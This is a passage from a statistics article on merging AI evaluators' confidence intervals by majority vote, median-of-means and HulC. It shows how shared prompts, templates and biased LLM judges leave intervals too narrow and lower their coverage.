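These results probably overstate how well majority vote would work for evaluators. A patient with a very unusual symptom score falls outside nearly every method's interval, so the methods tend to miss together and the vote's coverage stays near that of a single interval. An AI model's true accuracy is a fixed number, so it cannot be an outlier in this way. Evaluators' intervals miss together only because of what the evaluators share, and that pattern of sharing may lower the vote's coverage more.

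Wu and colleagues merged 90% prediction intervals by weighted vote in 24 simulation settings with 1,000 runs each. Coverage was between 90.1% and 91.6%, far above the worst case of 80%. A further limitation of these simulations is that in many runs one model had more than half of the total weight, so the vote just returned that model's interval. Even in a setting where two models were closely matched, one of them had a majority of the weight in about 85% of runs.

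Gasparin and Ramdas also ran one simulation with confidence intervals and shared data, which is closer to the situation of AI evaluators. Ten parties each estimated the same average from 100 observations, after adding noise for privacy. In one version, each party took 50%, 75% or 90% of its observations from the party before it. The merged interval contained the true average in practically all of the 10,000 runs, at every level of sharing. But this was an easy test, because the parties' nominally 90% intervals used a cautious formula and had about 98.8% coverage. With inputs that cautious, the theorem alone guarantees more than 97% coverage for the merged interval.

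### Buying the coverage back

If every evaluator reports a 97.5% interval (level 1 − α/2), the majority vote is again guaranteed at least 95% coverage. In the three-pool example, this correction reduces the vote's failure rate from 7.4% to 3.7%. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (Fermanian, Hebiri and Salmon, 2025) uses the same correction for sets of plant species. If the errors follow a bell curve, most of the extra width is unnecessary. With five evaluators and ρ = 0.5, the correction would raise coverage from 98.5%, which is already above the 95% target, to 99.5%.

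Knowing how the intervals depend on each other allows a stricter vote. With five independent 95% intervals, at least four contain the target quantity 97.7% of the time, so the combiner could require four votes and still have more than 95% coverage. Under arbitrary dependence, requiring four votes guarantees only 87.5% coverage.

Fermanian and colleagues show that some kinds of sharing reduce this advantage very little. In their application, a user submits several photographs of one plant, and the software produces a set of candidate species for each. All the sets depend on the same calibration photographs, which are examples of known species used to determine how large the sets must be. If the new photographs are statistically interchangeable with the calibration photographs of the same species, the number of sets that contain the right species has a known distribution. For 19 calibration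 photographs, five new ones and 95% sets, their formula gives a 96.4% probability that at least four sets contain the right species, so four votes would be enough here too.

Evaluators of AI models share data in less orderly ways than in the bell-curve model, but full records of what they shared would still be valuable. In that model, someone combining the intervals who knew that ρ was 0.5 could make the merged interval 20% narrower, for example 7.2 points instead of 9, and keep 95% coverage.

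### The running vote

Intervals are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when their order is shuffled. Five intervals from random halves of one team's prompts would be exchangeable. Five organisations with different graders and numbers of prompts would generally not produce exchangeable intervals.

For exchangeable intervals, Gasparin and Ramdas propose taking a new majority vote each time an interval arrives and keeping only the values that win every vote. The resulting set is never larger than the ordinary majority-vote set, and its guaranteed coverage is still 1 − 2α. The proof uses an inequality from *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (Ramdas and Manole, 2023). Markov's inequality bounds the probability that the overall share of misses reaches one half. When the misses are exchangeable, the same bound holds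 for the probability that the share reaches one half at any point as the intervals arrive.

With three evaluators, the running vote yields the overlap of the first two intervals, and the third interval has no effect. After the first interval arrives, a value must lie in it. After the second, it must lie in both, since one vote out of two is not a majority. After the third, it needs two votes out of three, which every remaining value already has.

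The overlap used by the running vote has at least 90% coverage by the Bonferroni inequality, even without exchangeability, while an ordinary vote among three intervals guarantees 92.5%. In the bell-curve model with ρ = 0.5, the overlap has 90.9% coverage and the ordinary vote has 97.9%. The running vote is narrower because it gives up some of the ordinary vote's excess coverage.

With five evaluators, the running vote includes a value only if it lies in both of the first two intervals and at least one of the next two. The fifth interval has no effect. For evaluators 1 to 5 of the earlier worked example, in that order, the running vote gives 47% to 54%, while the ordinary vote gives 47% to 57%. Since the early intervals matter most, putting the largest tests first may help. In *Combining evidence under dependence*, Gasparin (2025) found that similar rules for p-values were more powerful in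 a simulation when the largest samples came first.

With the running vote, the combiner can also publish an updated result after each report. The probability that at least one of these results misses the true value is at most 2α, so the combiner can stop once the result settles. This bound requires the reports to arrive in an order that preserves exchangeability, which may not hold if evaluators who finish early ran smaller or hastier tests.

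Gasparin and Ramdas expect exchangeable intervals to have coverage closer to 1 − α than to 1 − 2α, but they offer this as intuition. Exchangeable intervals can still lose coverage. The intervals in the three-pool example are exchangeable, because A, B and C have interchangeable roles, but their majority vote fails 7.4% of the time.

### Random orders and random thresholds

If the intervals are not exchangeable, the combiner can shuffle them before applying the running vote. This makes them exchangeable, so the 1 − 2α guarantee holds under arbitrary dependence. However, the result can depend heavily on the order. In the worked example, evaluator 5 reported an interval of 60% to 72%, far from most of the others. The running vote returns an empty set in the 40% of orders that place evaluator 5 among the first two, and a range between 4 and 10 points wide in the rest.

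Another option is to randomize the voting threshold. Gasparin and Ramdas draw *U* uniformly between 0 and 1 and keep the values that lie in more than a share 1/2 + *U*/2 of the intervals. If a share *m* of the intervals misses the target quantity, this rule misses it with probability 2*m*, or with certainty if *m* is at least one half. The average of *m* over all repetitions is at most α, so the rule misses at most 2α of the time.

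When the evaluators are independent, the random threshold uses nearly all of this allowance. With five evaluators, the ordinary vote misses about 0.12% of the time and the random-threshold vote almost 10%. For evaluators 1 to 5, the random threshold gives the same interval as the ordinary vote (47% to 57%) in 20% of draws, a narrower one (50% to 54%) in 40%, and an empty set in the other 40%.

In the Parkinson's data, both methods reduced the average width from 29.5 to about 20.7. Coverage fell to 91.8% with a random order and 92.3% with a random threshold. In the lasso simulation, coverage was 93% and 92%, respectively.

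A variant uses *U* as the threshold, so the number of votes required ranges from one to all of them. It misses with probability *m*, which restores the full 1 − α coverage, but its average width equals the average width of the inputs. For evaluators 1 to 5, the five equally likely results have total widths of 30, 16, 10, 4 and 0 points, which average 12, the width of each input. Picking one evaluator at random would give the same coverage and average width and would never produce an empty set.

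In *Derandomizing Simultaneous Confidence Regions for Band-Limited Functions*, Csáji and Horváth (2025) show how much the random draw matters. They computed 51 confidence bands for an unknown curve, each from 17 of the same 300 observations. They kept the data fixed and repeated only the random part of the vote, with 100 orders and 100 thresholds. Thresholds between 0 and 1 gave noisy results. Random orders and thresholds between 0.5 and 1 gave steadier results, and in further experiments they also gave narrower intervals on average than the original method. For those further experiments, they reported widths but not coverage.

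The 90% guarantee applies to a single draw of the random threshold, but people may be tempted to rerun the vote until they like the answer because the result varies between draws. If they keep drawing and always report the narrowest non-empty set, the guarantee can fall to that of the intersection, which is 75% for five 95% intervals. For evaluators 1 to 5, someone who did this with ten draws would almost certainly report 50% to 54%.

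Gasparin and Ramdas see no foolproof way to prevent such reruns. They recommend random rules for automated systems and the ordinary vote when people run the analysis. Anyone combining intervals who still wants a random order could draw it in public before any evaluator reports, which would at least make a second draw easy to notice.

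## Do median-of-means and HulC work when evaluators share data?

Median-of-means and HulC are earlier methods that closely resemble a majority vote. Median-of-means splits data into batches, averages within each batch and takes the median of the averages. HulC, short for "hull-based confidence", reports the range from the smallest batch estimate to the largest. Both methods require independent batches, so their guarantees fail badly if each evaluator is treated as a batch and the evaluators share data.

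### Median-of-means

Suppose a team wants to know the average computing cost of a model's attempts at a set of tasks. Most attempts are cheap, but a few cost a hundred times more, and one of these can distort a plain average. Median-of-means limits the damage in three steps:

1. Split the *n* observations at random into *K* batches of *m* observations each.
2. Average the observations within each batch.
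3. Take the median of the *K* averages.

One attempt with an extreme score can now distort only one batch's mean. Marks of 0 or 1 have no such outliers, so accuracy scores rarely need this protection.

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give a short proof that the method works. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single observation. By Chebyshev's inequality, each batch average lies within 2σ/√*m* of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further away only if at least half of the batch averages are. If the batches are independent, this is at most as likely as getting heads in at least half of *K* tosses of a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time. Hoeffding's inequality bounds that probability by

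exp(−*K*/8).

With 40 batches that may each fail a quarter of the time, the bound on the median's failure probability is 0.7%, and the exact coin-toss probability is 0.06%.

Median-of-means has an advantage over a plain average only at very small failure probabilities. If the team knows only σ and accepts one failure in a million, Chebyshev's inequality gives the plain average a margin of 1,000σ/√*n*, while median-of-means with 111 batches has a margin of about 21σ/√*n*. At a failure probability of 0.7%, both margins are about 12σ/√*n*.

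The proof uses independence only in the coin-toss step. Under arbitrary dependence, Markov's inequality has to replace that step. The expected number of bad batches is at most *K*/4, so the probability of at least *K*/2 bad batches is at most (*K*/4)/(*K*/2) = 1/2. *K* cancels, so the bound is the same for 40,000 batches as for 40.

Some error patterns reach this bound. Suppose that in half of all repetitions, 20 of the 40 batch averages, chosen at random each time, are far too low, and in the other half all 40 are fine. Each batch then fails in a quarter of all repetitions. The median fails in half of all repetitions if we define it as the lower of the two middle values.

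Ordinary correlation does less harm. In the previous section's bell-curve model, with a correlation of 0.5 and batches that each fail 25% of the time, the median of 40 averages fails about 11% of the time. The failure rate stays above 10% however many more batches are added, because taking the median doesn't reduce the error that all batches share.

Gasparin and Ramdas prove a version of the vote's guarantee for medians. If each estimate lies within a given distance of the target quantity with probability at least 1 − α, the median does so with probability at least 1 − 2α under arbitrary dependence. This gives the bound of 1/2 again when α = 1/4, and a bound of 90% when α = 0.05. The median of several evaluators' scores is therefore reliable if each score is already reliable, but getting a reliable estimate by combining many unreliable ones requires independence.

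### HulC

Kuchibhotla, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2021), in *The HulC*, proposed a way to build a confidence interval without a standard error. The analyst splits the data at random into *B* batches, computes an estimate from each, and reports the interval from the smallest estimate to the largest. The interval misses the target quantity only if all *B* estimates are too high or all are too low.

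How often this happens depends on the median bias of the estimates, which is

1/2 − min{P(estimate ≥ target), P(estimate ≤ target)},

or zero if this number is negative. An estimate that is too high 60% of the time and too low 40% of the time has a median bias of 0.1. An estimate with no median bias is like a fair coin that lands on either side of the target. If *B* such estimates are independent, they are all too high with probability 2^(−*B*) and all too low with the same probability, so the interval misses with probability

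2 × 2^(−*B*) = 2^(1−*B*).

Five batches give a miss probability of 6.25% and six give 3.1%, so at least 95% coverage requires six. To get exactly 95%, the full procedure uses five batches with probability 0.6 and six with probability 0.4.

If the median bias is Δ, the miss probability becomes (1/2 − Δ)^*B* + (1/2 + Δ)^*B*. A 95% interval needs seven batches for a median bias of 0.1, nine for 0.2 and 29 for 0.4. At 0.5 the estimates always fall on the same side of the true value, so no number of batches is enough.

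HulC works for many quantities whose standard error is hard to calculate, but its intervals are wider than standard ones. If the team in the chemistry example split its 400 prompts into six batches, the HulC interval would be about 14 points wide on average, compared with 9 points for the standard interval. Kuchibhotla and colleagues estimate that HulC intervals are 32% to 71% wider than standard ones for error levels between 20% and 1%.

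Median bias can be large when successes are rare. Suppose a model succeeds in 0.1% of attempts at some task, and each of six batches contains 100 attempts. About 90% of batches then contain no successes. In 55% of repetitions, all six batches score zero, and HulC returns an interval from 0% to 0%. Kuchibhotla and colleagues show that, for success rates, extending both ends by 0.69/*m*, where *m* is the number of attempts per batch, restores the guarantee. Here, the interval would become 0% to 0.69%, which contains the true rate.

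Other estimates need their own correction, and *Focused median bias reduction* (Benussi, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for it. One of the paper's simulations estimated how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of data in 20 dimensions. With 256 observations, the usual estimate was too low only 17% of the time, and the corrected one 53% of the time. HulC intervals built from corrected estimates had close to their stated coverage. The correction makes an estimate about equally likely to be too high or too low, but it does not account for dependence between batches.

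An error in the answer key also creates median bias. If a faulty key lowers the chemistry model's expected score by 7 points, most of the six batch scores will be too low, and the HulC interval will miss the correct value about half the time.

### Six evaluators as six batches

Suppose a combiner receives six evaluators' scores and reports the range from the lowest to the highest as a 97% interval. The 97% is correct if the evaluators' errors are independent and have no median bias. Unlike voting, this method uses only the scores, so it doesn't depend on whether the evaluators calculated their own intervals properly.

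When the errors are positively correlated, all six scores fall on the same side of the truth more often. The table below shows the coverage if the errors follow a bell curve and every pair has the same correlation.

| Correlation ρ | Coverage of the range of six scores |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96.9% |
| 0.2 | 89% |
| 0.375 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 32% |
| 1 | 0% |

The value of 0.375 comes from the earlier chemistry example, in which evaluators share all their prompts but collect their own responses. Even this moderate correlation makes the error rate more than six times as high as with independent evaluators. With a correlation of 1, all six evaluators report the same score, say 71%, so the interval runs from 71% to 71%. For comparison, the majority vote over five 95% intervals always had at least 95% coverage in this model.

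For a correlation of 0.5, the coverage can be worked out without a computer. Each evaluator's error is then √0.5 × (*Z* + *E*ₖ), with the common part *Z* and the separate part *E*ₖ defined as before. All *B* errors are positive exactly when −*Z* is smaller than every *E*ₖ. Since −*Z* follows the same bell curve as the *E*ₖ, it is equally likely to hold any position among the *B* + 1 values, so it is the smallest with probability 1/(*B* + 1). All errors are negative with the same probability, and the interval misses with probability

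2/(*B* + 1).

For six evaluators, this is 2/7, or 29%. Getting it down to 5% would take 39 evaluators, but six would get it below 5% if they were independent.

At higher correlations, adding evaluators helps even less. Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020) show in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* that the probability of *B* equally correlated errors all being positive shrinks roughly in proportion to *B*^(1 − 1/ρ). With ρ = 0.9, the exponent is −1/9, so halving the miss probability would take roughly 500 times as many evaluators.

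Real correlations are rarely all equal. If the six evaluators are really three pairs, and the two members of each pair grade the same responses with the same key, there are only three independent scores and the interval misses 25% of the time. For bell-curve errors with any pattern of correlations, *On the Approximability of Boolean Max-k-CSP* (2026), a paper on computational complexity, gives a lower bound on the probability that all of them are positive:

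2^(−*B*) × exp((*B* − *B*₀)/π).

*B*₀ can be read as the number of independent evaluators whose average would be as precise as the best weighted average of the actual *B*. Six evaluators with correlations of 0.5 are only as precise as 1.7 independent ones, and the bound implies that the range of their scores has at most 88% coverage. The true coverage is 71%, so the bound is loose, but it still implies that coverage is below 97% whenever *B*₀ is smaller than *B*.

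HulC's interval stops at the outermost estimates. Zhang and Shao (2014), in *On the Coverage Bound Problem of Empirical Likelihood Methods For Time Series*, studied confidence regions for time series that, similarly, can't extend beyond the range of estimates from successive blocks of data. They found serious undercoverage when neighbouring observations had a strong positive dependence. To remedy this, they let the region extend beyond the block estimates.

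Using more batches and dropping the extremes makes the problem worse. *Inference for Median and a Generalization of HulC* (2024) extends HulC to intervals between inner estimates, such as the second smallest and second largest of nine. With independent, median-unbiased estimates, that interval has 96% coverage. With normally distributed errors and a correlation of 0.5 between estimates, the true value is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions around the nine ordered estimates. Four of those positions lie outside the interval, so coverage is only 60%.

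### A vote over finished HulC intervals

Majority voting is still safe with HulC if each evaluator first builds a HulC interval from its own data. For example, an evaluator with 420 prompts splits them into six groups of 70, calculates each group's score and reports the range of the scores. The combiner then takes a majority vote over the evaluators' intervals.

The six groups within one evaluator's data must be independent for that evaluator's interval to have its stated coverage. The majority vote's guarantee holds however the intervals of different evaluators depend on each other, so two evaluators could even use the same 420 prompts and responses.

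With six groups per evaluator and no median bias, each interval has an error level of 3.1%. A vote over five such intervals has guaranteed coverage of 94.8%. With seven groups, the guarantee rises to 97.4%.

Evaluators must put related questions, such as all those about one passage of a reading test, in the same group. The interval is for generalised accuracy if the groups have different prompts, and for benchmark accuracy if they have new responses to the same prompts.

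For a plain success rate, evaluators have little reason to use HulC, because the Wilson score interval is usually narrower. HulC is more useful for quantities without a simple error formula, such as the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%.

### Removing the luck of one random split

Gasparin and Ramdas combined these methods with voting to address a different problem. HulC splits the data at random, so two analysts who apply it to the same data will usually get different intervals, and an analyst could keep splitting until a convenient interval appears. Median-of-means has the same problem, though it produces a single estimate instead of an interval.

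Their solution is to repeat the random split many times and combine the results. For HulC, they take a majority vote over the intervals. For median-of-means, they take the median of the repeated estimates, which they call the median of median-of-means. All the repetitions use the same data, so the results are strongly dependent, and any guarantee for the combined result must hold under that dependence.

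Taking the median of repeated estimates at most doubles the bound on the error probability. For large data sets with many large batches, ordinary median-of-means is off by more than about 1.77σ√(*t*/*n*) with probability at most 2*e*^(−*t*), for any positive *t*. For the median of repeated estimates, the bound is 4*e*^(−*t*). Increasing *t* by 0.69 cancels the doubling and, at a bound of 1%, widens the margin by about 6%.

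Because the repeated estimates are exchangeable, the 4*e*^(−*t*) bound holds simultaneously for every number of repetitions, so the analyst can stop once the result settles, as with the running vote. An alternative by Minsker uses every possible batch of a given size. Its margin is about 20% smaller, but it takes far more computing, since 210 observations can form more than 10 quadrillion different batches of ten.

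Gasparin and Ramdas tested how many times the data need to be split. They drew 210 observations from a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve but produces extreme values much more often. They split the data into 21 batches of ten, up to 70 times, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. On average, the median of median-of-means changed very little after about 25 splits. A skewed version of the distribution gave a similar result.

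For HulC, they again used 210 observations from the Student t distribution and split them into six batches of 35. The estimate from each batch was a median-of-means, with seven groups of five observations. This estimate has no median bias because the distribution is symmetric and the number of groups is odd.

The majority-vote interval was stable after about five splits. Over 5,000 runs, it had higher coverage than the running vote, which keeps only values that win the vote each time an interval is added. The running vote's coverage settled at around 1 − 2α, or 90%, close to its guaranteed minimum, whereas coverage in most of the earlier simulations stayed well above the guarantee. For 95% coverage from repeated HulC intervals, it is better to use the ordinary vote or start with more batches.

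Csáji and Horváth merged their confidence bands for the same reason. In all these cases, repetition removes the randomness from splitting the data but adds no information about the target quantity. If the 210 observations happen to be unusually high, every split will use those same high values.

### Extensions to dependent data

Several researchers have extended median-of-means to dependent data, usually to observations that arrive in sequence, such as daily prices or sensor readings. They assume that observations far apart in the sequence are almost independent.

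*Robust Nonparametric Methods for α-Mixing Sequences via Median-of-Means* (Lovas and Tukora, 2026) uses one of the weakest conditions of this kind, called strong mixing. The condition concerns pairs of events, where one depends only on the sequence up to some point and the other depends only on the sequence at least *d* steps later. The mixing coefficient at distance *d* is the largest gap, over all such pairs, between the probability that both events happen and the product of their separate probabilities. The coefficient is zero for independent observations, and strong mixing means that it approaches zero as *d* grows.

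The proof follows the usual one but replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a bound for fading dependence, which gives a weaker guarantee. For example, if the mixing coefficient shrinks like 1/*d*², the bound on the failure probability shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/*n*². With independent batches of a fixed size, the bound shrinks exponentially.

The result also allows for arbitrary errors in just under a quarter of the batches, provided that a sound batch fails with probability at most 1/4 and there are enough batches overall.

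Other extensions make similar assumptions. *Robust empirical mean Estimators* (2011) adds the number of batches times a measure of the remaining dependence to the failure probability. *Dependency-dependent Bounds for Sums of Dependent Random Variables* (2018) says the most popular approach is to approximate the sequence with independent blocks. It instead proposes building each block from observations that are far apart in the sequence, so that they depend little on each other.

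None of this helps much with evaluators, who have no natural order or distance. If six evaluators use the same answer key, the first and sixth share its faults as much as the first and second do. In the bell-curve model with a correlation of 0.5, any two evaluators' errors are both positive with probability 1/3, compared with 1/4 if the errors were independent. The mixing coefficient is therefore at least 1/12 at every distance, so it never approaches zero. A coefficient of 1/12 alone adds more than 4 to Lovas and Tukora's bound on the failure probability, which makes the bound useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

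The extensions could be useful within a single evaluation, for instance if an AI agent works through a long series of tasks and each task influences the next few. The evaluator would still have to know how quickly that influence fades. Lovas and Tukora note that mixing coefficients, which measure this, are rarely known in practice and are difficult to estimate from a single sequence.

There appears to be no published extension of HulC to dependent batches. A combiner who knew all the correlations between evaluators could calculate how much to widen the range of their scores. But if all six scores are identical, the range has zero width, and multiplying it by any factor leaves it at zero.

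## What happens when shared prompts make every interval too narrow?

The majority vote allows for any dependence between the evaluators' errors, but it assumes that each interval's stated error level is correct. Shared prompts can correlate the errors and also lead every evaluator to report too narrow an interval. The vote does not widen the intervals, so if most of them miss the true value, the combined result misses it too.

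### Two kinds of luck in one score

Suppose an evaluator draws *N* prompts at random from a large population and collects *R* responses to each. Every prompt has its own success rate *p*, the share of responses that the model would get right if it answered that prompt over and over. If the responses to a given prompt are independent, the variance of the average score is

(σ_b² + μ_w/*R*)/*N*.

The first part, σ_b², is the variance of success rates between prompts and measures the luck of drawing easy or hard ones. The second part, μ_w, is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all prompts and measures the luck of individual responses. Only μ_w is divided by *R*, because extra responses to a prompt can't change which prompts the evaluator drew.

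In the invented chemistry example, with success rates of 90% on easy questions and 30% on hard ones, σ_b² is 0.09 and μ_w is 0.15. With 400 prompts and one response to each, the standard error is 2.4 points. Five responses per prompt reduce it to 1.7 points, but adding more can't reduce it below 1.5 points.

The average score alone doesn't show how much of the variance is between questions and how much is within them. NIST compared two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models answered each question more consistently on word problems about small data tables than on a task about spotting invalid logic, but their results varied more between questions.

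Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both parts for 16 models on 99 recent coding problems. Each model wrote five solutions to each problem under each of two sets of instructions, and the LeetCode website's own tests marked them. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance of a single mark that comes from differences between prompts:

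ICC = σ_b²/(σ_b² + μ_w).

The median ICC was 0.744 under the more detailed instructions, with a range of 0.59 to 0.95, compared with only 0.375 in the chemistry example. On average, the models passed or failed all five attempts on about 80% of the problems, so a second attempt usually added no information. For the median model, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for generalised accuracy by at most 14%. These figures come from one coding benchmark at a fairly low temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's responses vary. A higher temperature would probably lower the ICC.

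### Counting responses as if they were prompts

An evaluator with 99 problems and five responses to each has 495 marks, and may be tempted to put *n* = 495 into the standard formula. This pooled calculation gives a variance of (σ_b² + μ_w)/(*NR*). Dividing the true variance for generalised accuracy by the pooled one gives the design effect:

1 + (*R* − 1) × ICC.

With five responses per problem and an ICC of 0.744, the design effect is 3.98, so the interval should be √3.98 ≈ 2 times as wide as the pooled one. Zhou and colleagues found a median factor of 2.05 when they calculated the intervals by resampling whole problems.

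The pooled interval is also wrong for benchmark accuracy, but there it is about twice as wide as necessary. The set of problems is fixed, so only the responses vary and the variance is μ_w/(*NR*). To check coverage, the researchers simulated 1,000 data sets with the same mix of problem difficulty as for one model, Qwen-Plus. All three methods below aim for 95% coverage.

| Interval | Average width | Contains benchmark accuracy | Contains generalised accuracy |
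|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of problems | 4.1 points | 93.6% | 34.7% |
| Pooled | 8.4 points | 100% | 66.6% |
| Resampling problems, then responses | 17.3 points | 100% | 95.6% |

The narrowest interval works well for the quantity it was designed to estimate and fails only when someone treats it as an interval for generalised accuracy. In simulations based on two other models, it contained generalised accuracy 48% of the time for one and 12% for the other.

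### Five evaluators with the same 99 problems

Suppose five evaluators each collect five new responses per problem on the same 99 problems and report a valid 95% interval for benchmark accuracy. The combiner takes a majority vote of the five intervals and presents the result as an interval for generalised accuracy.

All five errors contain the same part from the choice of problems, with variance σ_b²/*N*. Each also has a separate part from the evaluator's own responses, with variance μ_w/(*RN*). The correlation between two evaluators' errors is the shared variance divided by the total:

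σ_b²/(σ_b² + μ_w/*R*).

If the variance of a single mark is set to 1, the median ICC gives σ_b² = 0.744 and μ_w = 0.256. The correlation is then 0.744/(0.744 + 0.256/5) = 0.94.

Leaving out the common factor 1/√*N*, each interval extends 1.96 × √(0.256/5) = 0.44 either side of the score. But the difference between the score and generalised accuracy has a standard deviation of √0.795 = 0.89. The interval therefore reaches only half a standard deviation in each direction, and a normally distributed difference falls within that range 38% of the time.

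The vote hardly helps. By the earlier formula for the median of five correlated scores, the variance falls from 1 to 0.94 + 0.287 × 0.06 ≈ 0.95, which raises coverage to 39%. Coverage still rounds to 39% with any larger number of evaluators. This doesn't contradict the vote's theorem, which guarantees no coverage when each interval has an error level of 0.62.

The correlation of 0.94 would not be a problem by itself. If five equally correlated evaluators had reported valid 95% intervals for generalised accuracy, the majority vote would have covered it 95.5% of the time. With intervals that are too narrow, pooling all five would give 69% coverage, compared with 67% for one.

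Collecting more responses makes the problem worse, as the same calculation shows for other values of *R*:

| Responses per problem | Correlation of errors | Coverage of one interval | Coverage of a vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 55% | 57% |
| 5 | 0.94 | 38% | 39% |
| 20 | 0.98 | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.997 | 9% | 9% |

At 100 responses per problem, the five evaluators would report very narrow intervals in almost the same place. The merged interval would miss generalised accuracy in 91% of repetitions, though a reader could easily mistake their agreement for strong confirmation.

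Shared prompts are less of a problem when the target is the difference between two models. If both models answer the same prompts, a hard prompt tends to lower both scores, and much of the effect cancels. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that random variation in their responses typically contributed more to the noise in the difference than the choice of questions. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on coding tasks, the standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the standard error from sampling one response per task. With that ratio and five responses per task, a fixed-set interval for the difference would cover the generalised difference about 93% of the time.

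### Different prompts from the same source

Evaluators who write their own prompts can also get intervals that are too narrow if they all start from the same material. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems made from templates, each yielding many variants with different names and numbers. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew 100 of these problems from varying numbers of templates and tested a small mathematics model on them.

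| Templates | Variants of each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary interval is calculated as if all 100 problems were independent, so it stayed about 13.5 points wide in every row while the true spread more than tripled. The design effect formula still applies if we count variants of a template instead of responses to a prompt. The ICC between variants was about 0.74, so ten variants per template give a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7. The interval should therefore be √7.7, or about 2.8, times as wide.

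Suppose five evaluators each write ten variants of the same ten templates. No two of them use the same prompt, but their errors have a correlation of 0.97. One ordinary interval covers generalised accuracy 52% of the time, and the majority vote of all five covers it 53% of the time. Someone combining the intervals would miss this correlation if they only checked for duplicate prompts.

The effect of a shared source varies widely between benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, takes its 500 tasks from 12 software repositories. Success is only weakly correlated among tasks from the same repository, with a median ICC of 0.034 across the 129 systems that Qiu examined. Even 40 tasks from a single repository reduced coverage only to 83%. By contrast, *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Its ICC is about 0.9 and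 its design effect about 40, so its thousands of questions carry as much information as roughly 130 independent ones. The correct interval extends 7.5 points either side of the score. The naive one extends only 1.2 points, which would give it about 25% coverage.

The usual fix is to resample whole sources instead of single questions, but this requires a fair number of sources. In Qiu's tests, such intervals covered the target 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one, since a single repository gives no information about how repositories differ. Estimating the ICC from other data worked better. Qiu used mathematics questions kept out of the test, or other systems' results on SWE-bench, and widened the ordinary intervals accordingly, which raised their coverage to between 93% and 98%.

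The same widening failed for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. With ten templates, coverage was only 76%. Evaluators often report such scores when they want to know what a model can do at its best.

### Benchmarks with few questions

Standard confidence intervals from small benchmarks contain the true value too rarely, even when the questions are unrelated. Bowyer and colleagues measured 92.5% coverage for 95% intervals on 100 questions. If five evaluators report intervals with that coverage, the majority vote's guaranteed coverage falls from 91.7% to 87.5%.

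The loss can be much larger when a model gets nearly everything right. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 95% and each evaluator asks 20 questions. The model gets all 20 right 36% of the time, and the standard formula then gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which excludes the true value. A majority vote of five evaluators with separate questions has about 75% coverage. If all five grade the same responses, the vote has 64% coverage, the same as a single interval. The Wilson score interval for 20 correct answers out of 20 runs from about 84% to 100%, which includes the true value.

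Bowyer and colleagues also simulated small benchmarks with groups of related questions, such as several about one passage. The standard intervals contained the true value less often than their stated rate, and so did intervals with the usual correction for grouping. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups explicitly had the right coverage at every size they tried. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, did poorly in their tests of ungrouped questions too. Arawjo also warns against using the bootstrap for evaluations with fewer than 100 items in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026).

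### A bias that every evaluator shares

The bias from a wrong answer key or a lenient grader stays the same in every repetition, unlike the error from randomly choosing prompts.

Suppose the shared bias is two standard errors, which is about 4.6 points for a 400-prompt test of a model with a true accuracy of 70%. An interval that extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score then contains the true accuracy 48% of the time, because the evaluator's own chance error must offset part of the bias. The next table gives the coverage for several sizes of bias if the evaluators' chance errors are independent.

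| Shared bias, in standard errors | One interval | Vote of 5 | Vote of 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 83% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 48% | 47% | 41% |
| 3 | 15% | 3% | nearly 0% |

Adding evaluators lowers the majority vote's coverage once a single interval's coverage falls below 50%, which happens at a bias of about 1.96 standard errors. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which says that as the number of independent voters grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if each voter is right more than half the time, and almost certain to be wrong if each is right less than half the time. With a bias of two standard errors, the decline is slow, and it takes about 5,000 evaluators to bring the vote's coverage down to 1%. With a bias of three standard errors, five evaluators are enough to make its coverage very low.

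A fixed bias also reduces coverage more when tests are larger. If each evaluator uses 1,600 prompts instead of 400, the standard error halves, so the same 4.6-point bias equals four standard errors instead of two, and a single interval covers the true value 2% of the time.

An ordinary LLM judge can produce a bias of this size. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula. If the model's true accuracy is θ, and the judge accepts a share *q*₁ of the correct responses and rejects a share *q*₀ of the wrong ones, the expected score is

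θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀).

If a judge accepts 98% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones, a model with a true accuracy of 70% gets an expected score of 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 20% = 74.6%, which is 4.6 points too high. A model with a true accuracy of 30% gets 43.4%, which is 13.4 points too high.

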